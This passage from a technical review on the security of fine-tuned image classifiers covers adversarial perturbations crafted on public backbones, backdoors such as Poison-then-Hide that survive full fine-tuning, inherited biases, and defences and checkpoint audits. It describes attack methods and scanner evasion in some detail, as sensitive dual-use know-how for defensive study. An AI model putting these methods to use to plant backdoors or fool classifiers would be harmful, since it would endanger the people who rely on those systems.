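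The perturbation budget usually rules out an exact match, but a near match can be enough. The limit Nern and colleagues used to bound the harm from an attack also applies here. With a linear final layer $W$, each class's score differs from its score for $x_t$ by at most the remaining feature distance times the length of that class's row in $W$. The attacker can't see $W$ but can reduce the distance using the public file alone. If the longest row of $W$ has length 2 and the remaining feature distance is 0.5, no score differs by more than 1, so the altered image receives the same label as $x_t$ whenever the top class of $x_t$ leads by more than 2.

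Bolun Wang's group found that classifiers for faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers were vulnerable to attacks prepared on the public pre-trained network. The iris, traffic sign and flower classifiers started from ImageNet checkpoints. An attacker who wants to cause any error, rather than a specific one, compares the image with as few as five others and alters it to imitate the one whose features it can match most closely.

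*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) showed that an attacker doesn't need an example of any target class. The attacker searches for an input that makes one feature very large and leaves the others near zero. The final layer multiplies that feature by one weight per class, so the class with the largest weight gets the highest score. For example, if the feature is 10 and its weights for two classes are −0.1 and 0.4, the scores are −1 and 4, and the second class gets a probability of 99.3%. The classifier usually chooses some class with high confidence, but the attacker cannot predict which one.

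One such attack was tested on VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network, with a new final layer trained to recognise five people. The classifier accepted 87.8% of the attack's constructed inputs as one of the five with at least 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of photographs of strangers. With twenty people to recognise, it accepted 79.2% of the constructed inputs. An attack that relied only on queries reached 76.1% but needed about a million queries, so limiting queries stops that attack but not one prepared in advance. The constructed inputs had no perturbation budget and need not resemble a face. The rates therefore matter for an unattended face lock but are not comparable with results for slightly altered photographs.

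*Headless Horseman* (2020) also describes an attack that uses neither the final layer nor the class labels. The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%. The paper attributes the vulnerability to the same expressive features that make transfer learning successful.

### Full fine-tuning weakens the attack but does not remove it

Full fine-tuning changes the backbone, so features that match in the public network may no longer match in the new one. But fine-tuning moves the weights comparatively little, so a perturbation may still work. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested this with ResNet-18 on five datasets, using a version of Rezaei and Liu's attack that alters real images by a limited amount. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, both in per cent. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the model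 gets wrong after the perturbation.

| Dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 84.2 / 96.1 | 81.8 / 89.4 | 70.8 / 6.0 |
| Birds | 67.0 / 96.5 | 77.7 / 50.3 | 69.8 / 6.1 |
| Human actions | 73.6 / 92.5 | 77.2 / 73.8 | 51.9 / 5.8 |
| Indoor scenes | 72.5 / 89.0 | 75.4 / 54.8 | 59.9 / 6.7 |
| Flowers | 88.5 / 86.4 | 95.7 / 14.1 | 87.4 / 3.0 |

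Full fine-tuning reduced attack success on every dataset, but the fine-tuned models remained far more vulnerable than the from-scratch models. The low rates for training from scratch show only that perturbations made on the ImageNet checkpoint seldom work on a network that doesn't share its weights, not that the from-scratch models are robust in general.

The budget was 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 102 grey levels, enough for changes anyone would notice. Random noise that strong would probably confuse most undefended networks, so the low rates for the from-scratch models suggest that the actual changes were often smaller. Even so, the table does not show how well an attack limited to 8/255 would work.

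Attacks succeeded more often when the new network's weights and features stayed closer to the checkpoint's. This explains why DELTA, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes in the features, was easier to attack than plain fine-tuning. Attacks on DELTA had success rates from 43.7% to 95.7%, although it had the highest clean accuracy on all five datasets. Closeness to the checkpoint may also explain the high success rate on Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet.

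In Jiaming Zhang's experiments, by contrast, direct attacks became more damaging as the new task moved further from ImageNet. The two results are compatible because a perturbation prepared on the checkpoint exploits only what the fine-tuned network still shares with the checkpoint, while a direct attack can exploit any weakness. An MNIST classifier might therefore resist checkpoint attacks better than an Imagenette classifier and still be easier to attack directly. This is an untested guess, and Zhang's universal perturbations, which were also computed on the checkpoint, did fool models fine-tuned for other tasks.

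Yuanhao Ban and Yinpeng Dong designed an attack specifically for this setting in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the attack needs neither the pre-training data nor the new task's data. Lei, Yang and Zhang compared it with three other attacks on classifiers built from backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Ban and Dong's attack was the most consistent and reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to nearly 20%, while an older universal perturbation left it near 80% in some cases. These CIFAR-10 figures don't show how well the attack works on a fine-tuned ImageNet checkpoint.

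### What an attacker gains from knowing more

An attacker might also know the new task's dataset or how the company trained the classifier. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such knowledge helps. They started from 21 backbones trained by self-supervised methods, mostly on ImageNet. To adapt the backbones to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Pets and Flowers, they added one or three new layers and trained either all the weights or only the new layers, which gave 352 models. The paper's figure of about 20,000 is the number of attacks from one model on another.

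For each target model, perturbations were computed on proxy models that started from the same backbone as the target but could differ from it in dataset, training method or number of new layers. The success of these perturbations was then compared with that of a white-box attack on the target itself.

Attack success fell most when the attacker did not know whether the target had been fully fine-tuned. Not knowing the dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of new layers had the smallest. Proxy attacks came close to white-box success when the target had a frozen backbone. They were much less effective against fully fine-tuned targets, and knowing more about how those targets were trained hardly helped. This agrees with the difference between linear probing and full fine-tuning in Chin's experiments.

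An attack on the backbone alone did better than almost all the proxy attacks. It uses PGD to turn an image's features away from their original direction, by maximising

$$1 - \cos\big(f_0(x+\delta),\, f_0(x)\big).$$

Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack was nearly as successful as a white-box attack for both training methods. This may be because it disturbs the features without regard to any set of classes, whereas a proxy's final layer steers the perturbation towards errors between the proxy's own classes.

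The paper also claims that this attack beats strong query-only attacks, but the comparison is weak because Square Attack was allowed only 10 queries per image. AutoAttack allows it up to 5,000, and the paper says that query-only attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

Another conclusion, that the backbone weights are as useful to an attacker as all the other training information, rests on an experiment in which both attackers had the weights. The attacker who supposedly lacked them used proxies trained with the target's settings except for the batch size, but these proxies started from the same public backbone as the target. The result shows that training details add little once the attacker has the backbone, but not how useful they are without it.

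### Defences and what they cost

A simple defence against Rezaei and Liu's attack is to reject inputs with abnormally large features. The largest feature value they saw for a natural face was 47, while they set the attack's target at 1,000. When they lowered the target to 50, the success rate fell to 0.0007%, although a limit that low may also reject some genuine faces. Such a limit would not stop an attack that imitates the features of a real image, such as Bolun Wang's.

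They also replaced the usual final layer with a classifier that checks whether the features resemble those of known faces. It rejected every constructed input, but it was less accurate than the ordinary final layer, at 95.6%, and it accepted 7.4% of strangers.

Chin and colleagues' defence, Renofeation, removes the shared starting weights. It begins with random weights and trains the network to imitate the checkpoint's features on the new task's images:

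$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda\sum_l \|f_l(x,\theta) - f_l(x,\theta_0)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss, $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the checkpoint's weights. To avoid copying its weaknesses too, training randomly drops 10% of the features and later averages weights saved every 500 steps.

Renofeation reduced attack success to between 2.9% and 11.1%. Compared with full fine-tuning, clean accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.9 points on birds, actions and indoor scenes, and fell by 0.1 points on flowers and 3.7 on dogs. Without the dropped features and averaging, the random start still left attack success between 7.3% and 60.8%.

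The method's main drawback is its longer training, which takes 90,000 steps, not counting the averaging stage, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. It also works less well on very small datasets, because the network has fewer images to learn the checkpoint's features from. With a third of the training images, it was 0.8 to 7.7 points less accurate than DELTA. Chin and colleagues tested it only against perturbations made on the checkpoint, so their results don't show how well it resists direct attacks, or an attacker who knows of the defence and trains a proxy by the same recipe.

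Lei and colleagues' method, ZePAD, combines three networks. Two are public backbones from different self-supervised methods, fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The third is trained on clean images from the defender's own dataset. Each has its own classification layers, and the combined prediction gives more weight to a more confident network. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from network $i$, its weight is proportional to

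$$m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}.$$

With top probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the first network receives 75% of the total weight.

The paper claims this protects the classifier without reducing its accuracy on clean images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 11 backbones, first on clean images and then under an attack prepared on the public backbone with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

| Pre-training data | New task | Undefended | ZePAD |
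|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.3 / 22.4 | 93.6 / 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 82.6 / 52.0 | 82.5 / 73.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 69.7 / 14.9 | 93.2 / 73.4 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 65.2 / 12.8 | 94.4 / 85.8 |

"Zero sacrifice" is not accurate as a general claim, because the averages include some losses in clean accuracy. Of the 11 backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10, four lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, by up to 3.8 points, and six lost it on STL-10. In a further test with ten pairs of public backbones, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell for every pair, by 1.9 points on average and 6.3 at worst.

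The large gains in clean accuracy in the ImageNet rows probably come more from a weak baseline than from the defence. The undefended classifiers reached only 69.7% on CIFAR-10, whereas Kornblith's linear probe on a larger ImageNet network reached 91.8%. ZePAD includes a third network trained on the new task's images, so a model fully fine-tuned or trained from scratch would be a fairer comparison. Lei and colleagues don't report how well that third network resists the attack by itself. Chin's results suggest it might resist well, simply because the attacker doesn't have its weights.

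Even in the tests that the paper calls white-box, the attacker knows the two public backbones but not the third network, so these tests do not measure resistance to a direct attack on the whole system. Average accuracy for five backbones under the usual attack fell from 79.5% to 57.8% when the perturbation budget rose from 10/255 to 16/255. ZePAD requires running adversarial fine-tuning twice and training the third network. It also takes 32% more time per prediction and uses 2.3 times as much graphics memory.

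### Testing whether secrecy protects a classifier

The owner of a fine-tuned model can measure this risk by comparing the effects of perturbations made on the public backbone, an unrelated network and the model itself. The comparison needs the unrelated network because adversarial examples often transfer even between networks that share no weights.

1. Train two from-scratch models with the same architecture and different random seeds. Use one as the unrelated source of perturbations and keep the other as a comparison model.
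2. Select test images that both the fine-tuned model and the comparison model classify correctly. For Imagenette, take them from the clean split. Arakelyan and colleagues count every wrong answer after an attack as a success, which includes images that the model already misclassified.
3. On the public backbone, search for the perturbation that moves each image's features furthest, as for the sensitivity score. Repeat the search on the unrelated network, with the same budget, number of steps and random starts. Use several budgets, such as 1, 4 and 8 grey levels.
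4. Attack the fine-tuned model directly with AutoAttack at the same budgets.
5. Measure the fine-tuned model's accuracy on all three sets, and the comparison model's accuracy on the first two. Save the perturbed images without rounding.

Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 80% on perturbations from the unrelated network, 35% on those from the public backbone and 10% under direct attack. The 45-point gap between the first two scores suggests an inherited weakness, provided the comparison model shows no similar gap. If it does, the perturbations from the public backbone are probably just more damaging to any network. In this example, keeping the fine-tuned weights secret protects only 25 points of accuracy (35% versus 10%), and a better attack on the backbone could reduce that further. If the model scored lower on the public-backbone perturbations than under direct attack, the direct attack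 would be too weak and would need checking.

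## Backdoors and biases that survive fine-tuning

Perturbations made using the public backbone exploit weaknesses that any ordinarily trained network has. A checkpoint may also contain narrower faults that cause errors only when an image contains a particular pattern. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker planted, so that some of the backbone's features respond to a trigger that clean test images lack. Researchers call the fault a bias if the network learned it from its training photographs. The features then respond to something common, such as a wire fence, and can cause errors without an attacker.

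Backdoors and biases can both survive fine-tuning because training changes the weights only in directions that the new images cover, as in the linear network of Kumar and colleagues. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a linear classifier therefore stays as sensitive as before to any pattern orthogonal to all of those images.

Suppose one input of such a classifier describes the ordinary content and another is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The pre-trained weights on these inputs are 1 and 5. Fine-tuning on trigger-free images changes the first weight to −3 but leaves the second at 5. An image with content 1 now scores −3, and adding the trigger raises its score to 2, which changes the predicted class. Weight decay would shrink the second weight, but only by about 0.5% over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of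 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005.

This holds only roughly in a deep network, because the trigger and the new task share many filters, and fine-tuning changes those filters. How much of a backdoor or bias survives therefore depends on which layers the builder updates.

### Early backdoors relied on frozen layers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained an MNIST classifier on additional digits that had a small bright mark in one corner and a wrong label. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, versus 0.50% for a normal network, but it gave the attacker's label to over 99% of marked digits.

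They then tested whether a backdoor survives transfer. They planted one in a network for US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained its fully connected layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new classifier reached 74.9% accuracy on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A classifier built from an unaltered network reached 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoored classifier's accuracy on triggered images was 8.6 points lower. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened backdoor, which also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3%.

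*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a latent backdoor that can target a class the checkpoint doesn't have yet. The backdoor makes images with the trigger produce the same internal features as images of the target class, such as one person's face. It stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the network for a task that includes that person. In tests on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, the fine-tuned networks gave the attacker's label to between 96.6% and 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with an unaltered checkpoint on three of the tasks, but 5.6 points lower on faces.

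All these results depended on the builder freezing the layers that held the backdoor. When Yao and colleagues put it in layer 14 of a 16-layer face network, updating any earlier layer reduced its success rate to zero. Full fine-tuning therefore seemed to remove the backdoor, though it reduced accuracy somewhat when the new dataset was small.

### Newer backdoors survive full fine-tuning

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) altered PyTorch's ImageNet ResNet-50 to carry a backdoor that stays inactive until a user fine-tunes all the weights on clean images. The attacker has to guess the user's task and collect some images for it, but needs no access to the user's data or code. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255.

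After fine-tuning on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes, the classifier had 92.9% clean accuracy. It labelled 87.1% of triggered images "parking lot", up from 0.01% before fine-tuning. Four older attacks reached 2.3% to 22.4% in the same test. The lowest figure, for the latent backdoor, is no better than chance, since about one image in 45 does show a parking lot. When the builder fine-tuned on a different collection of aerial photographs, the new backdoor still changed the label to "parking lot" for 87.5% of images from other classes.

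Jin and colleagues used images of house numbers to prepare a backdoor in a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on house numbers, the trigger made the model classify 45.2% of images from other classes as the attacker's chosen digit. That rate was a more reassuring 0.04% after fine-tuning on MNIST. However, they did not test a backdoor prepared with MNIST itself, which anyone can download.

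Fine-tuning on a public dataset might erase such a backdoor, because the builder's data would include the attacker's images with their correct labels. On RESISC, training on correctly labelled copies of all the poisoned images reduced attack success from 99.7% to zero, but results varied greatly between runs when only a quarter or half of the images were included. This overlap is not a dependable defence, because much of the backdoor survived in the house-number experiment, where the builder's data also contained the attacker's images.

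Other ways of reusing a checkpoint are not clearly safer. In a single run with LoRA on house numbers, the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, about as often as after full fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors confined to the parts of robot-control models that fine-tuning barely changes. After clean fine-tuning, these backdoors still had an average success rate of 95.3% on one simulated benchmark.

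Some builders instead train a new network to copy the checkpoint's outputs. According to *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), this can pass on a backdoor even when all the images used for copying are clean, as long as they contain the patterns the backdoor relies on. Renofeation also trains a new network to imitate a checkpoint, but Chin and colleagues tested it only against perturbations.

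### Detection and repair

Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign every image to a given class, and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. DECREE runs a similar search on the backbone alone. Jin and colleagues tested both on five altered ResNet-50 checkpoints, and neither detected any of them. After fine-tuning, DECREE again missed all five, while Neural Cleanse flagged one but identified the wrong classes. Neither raised a false alarm on ten clean networks.

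Attempts to remove the backdoor worked at first, but further fine-tuning on clean images partly restored it. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, and MIMIC trains a repaired network using a reference network. The table gives the percentage of triggered RESISC images that received the attacker's label.

| Repair | Right after repair | After further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
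| Fine-Pruning of the checkpoint | 0.2 | 60.5 |
| Fine-Pruning of the fine-tuned model | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| MIMIC on the checkpoint, clean reference | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC on the checkpoint, pruned reference | 3.8 | 47.5 |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, clean reference | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, pruned reference | 2.9 | 25.1 |

Pruning the fine-tuned model also lowered its clean accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%, so a builder would fine-tune it again. MIMIC worked best with a reference network known to be clean, but a builder who has one could fine-tune that network instead.

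Two newer tools did no better. MARTINI left attack success at 81.5% after further fine-tuning, and DeDe, which filters suspicious images, rejected 79% to 89% of clean ones. CLIP-Inspector, the exception, flagged all five altered CLIP models and reduced attack success to 2.2% with 95.1% clean accuracy, but it works only on CLIP.

### Biases learned from ordinary pictures

Salman and colleagues studied biases from a planted cue, from natural cues that they exaggerated, and from cues already present in ImageNet. For the planted cue, they pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures without changing the labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on this modified ImageNet and transferred it to datasets that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to test images then caused errors on every dataset. The effect was strong with a frozen backbone and weaker after full fine-tuning. With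 other architectures, full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 removed most of the effect. The number of dog pictures with the square made no consistent difference to the transferred model.

They also tried to correct the bias by adding the square at random to images of all classes in the new dataset. This worked with full fine-tuning, but only partly with a frozen backbone. As in the linear example, the new images cover the direction of the square, so training can change the weights that respond to it.

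A natural cue was harder to remove. The researchers trained a network to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. Even after full fine-tuning, it relied on gender more than a network pre-trained on balanced data. Similarly, a network pre-trained on images in which people appeared with dogs but not cats remained sensitive to people after fine-tuning on images without any.

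Salman and colleagues tested cues already in ImageNet without changing the training data. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, so a network trained on it associates wire mesh and yellow circles with particular labels. CIFAR-10 has neither class. When they laid a mesh or a yellow circle over CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of fine-tuned models shifted heavily towards a few classes, whether the backbone was frozen or updated. Models trained from scratch still spread their predictions almost evenly. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so a heavy shift must include many errors. An even spread can also include errors, so accuracy on the altered images would be a more direct measure.

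### Texture preference and handwritten digits

The best-known bias of ImageNet networks is their tendency to classify objects by texture rather than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings chose the shape 81% of the time and was more robust to most distortions, but not to blur.

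Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a forced choice between conflicting cues does not show how much a network relies on each. They removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured the effect. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and modern training methods or architectures such as ConvNeXt reduced this reliance. This is partly compatible with the earlier finding of texture bias, because a network can depend on small pieces of contour and still make little use of the overall outline.

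Digits are distinguished mainly by their overall arrangement. A handwritten 6 and 9, for example, have similar strokes in different positions and almost no texture. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which resemble digits more than photographs do. Some of that gap may come from the unfamiliar style rather than from a preference for texture. Still, the gap is consistent with the poor results that Ramalho and colleagues got from frozen ImageNet features on MNIST.

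Full fine-tuning clearly teaches the model how strokes are arranged, since accuracy on clean digits exceeds 99%. But MNIST's backgrounds are plain black, so training has little opportunity to weaken the model's responses to texture. A fine-tuned model might therefore misread digits on patterned paper that a from-scratch model reads correctly. Neither texture study tested digits, so this is only a prediction. It could be tested quickly by comparing the two models on the striped images in MNIST-C.

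### Which faults affect official ImageNet weights

The evidence for texture preference almost certainly applies to official weights, because the ordinary ResNet-50 in that study scored 76.13% on ImageNet, exactly the accuracy PyTorch lists for its original ResNet-50 file. The evidence for the fence and tennis-ball biases comes from networks that Salman and colleagues trained on unaltered ImageNet images. Official networks were trained on the same images and probably share these biases, but the experiments did not test them.

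The backdoors, the yellow square and the gender bias appeared only in networks whose weights or training data the researchers had altered. None of these studies found a backdoor in official ImageNet weights. The main danger is from re-uploaded or modified files and checkpoints from unknown publishers.

### Checking a checkpoint

The checks below start with the cheapest. The last two also apply to official weights.

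1. **Origin and file hash.** Download the file from the original publisher and compare its full SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the contents, with a value from a separate trusted source. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks, 22 entries had no hash. One file did not match its listed hash, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned this. PyTorch's file names include only the first eight digits of the hash, which a forger could match in about four billion attempts. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the file, but not that the publisher's original was clean. If a re-uploaded file claims to contain official weights, compare it with the official ones number by number. Testing accuracy is less reliable. The altered ResNet-50 in *Poison-then-Hide* scored 75.6% on ImageNet, well below the 80% of the file it came from but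 close to PyTorch's older one.
2. **Trigger scans.** Scan the fine-tuned model as well as the checkpoint, because a scan for suspicious classes can't find one that the checkpoint doesn't have. An alarm is a good reason to switch to another checkpoint. Silence means little for a ResNet.
3. **Counterfactual tests.** Add a suspected cue to test images and count how many correct answers become wrong. Useful cues include a wire mesh, a yellow circle, a hat and a small square in a corner. Repeat the test with a plain grey patch of the same size, since covering part of the object causes errors too. For Imagenette, a yellow circle may also resemble the golf balls in one of its classes, so a shift towards that class is not necessarily an inherited fault.
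4. **Comparison with a from-scratch model.** Run the same tests on a model trained only on the new dataset. If the mesh reverses 30% of the fine-tuned model's correct answers and 4% of the from-scratch model's, while the grey patch reverses 3% for both, the checkpoint is the likely source. If both models fail, the new dataset probably contains the bias itself. Many ImageNet photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, for instance, and Imagenette includes those photographs.

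If the tests reveal a bias, the builder can add the cue at random to training images of every class and fine-tune all the weights. This removed the yellow-square bias but may not remove biases from subtler cues, so the builder needs to repeat the counterfactual test afterwards.

ReMoS is a more general remedy that doesn't require knowing the cue. It identifies the weights that matter for the new task and discards others before fine-tuning. This assumes that many faults depend on weights the task doesn't need. Ziqi Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested ReMoS on seven kinds of fault, four networks and eight datasets, including language tasks. It reduced inherited faults by 63% to 86% on the vision tasks, and accuracy fell by 3% on average.

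In a later comparison, *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) found a smaller benefit from ReMoS. A ResNet-18 with dropout inherited 44% of faults under ordinary fine-tuning, 20% under ReMoS and 12% under the paper's own method, SeaM, which removes more weights. ReMoS thus reduced inheritance by 55%, less than in any of the results reported for its original vision tests. Both methods are older than the backdoors designed to survive full fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues did not include either among the seven defences they tested. Such a backdoor may use the same features as the new task, in which case discarding irrelevant weights would leave it in place.
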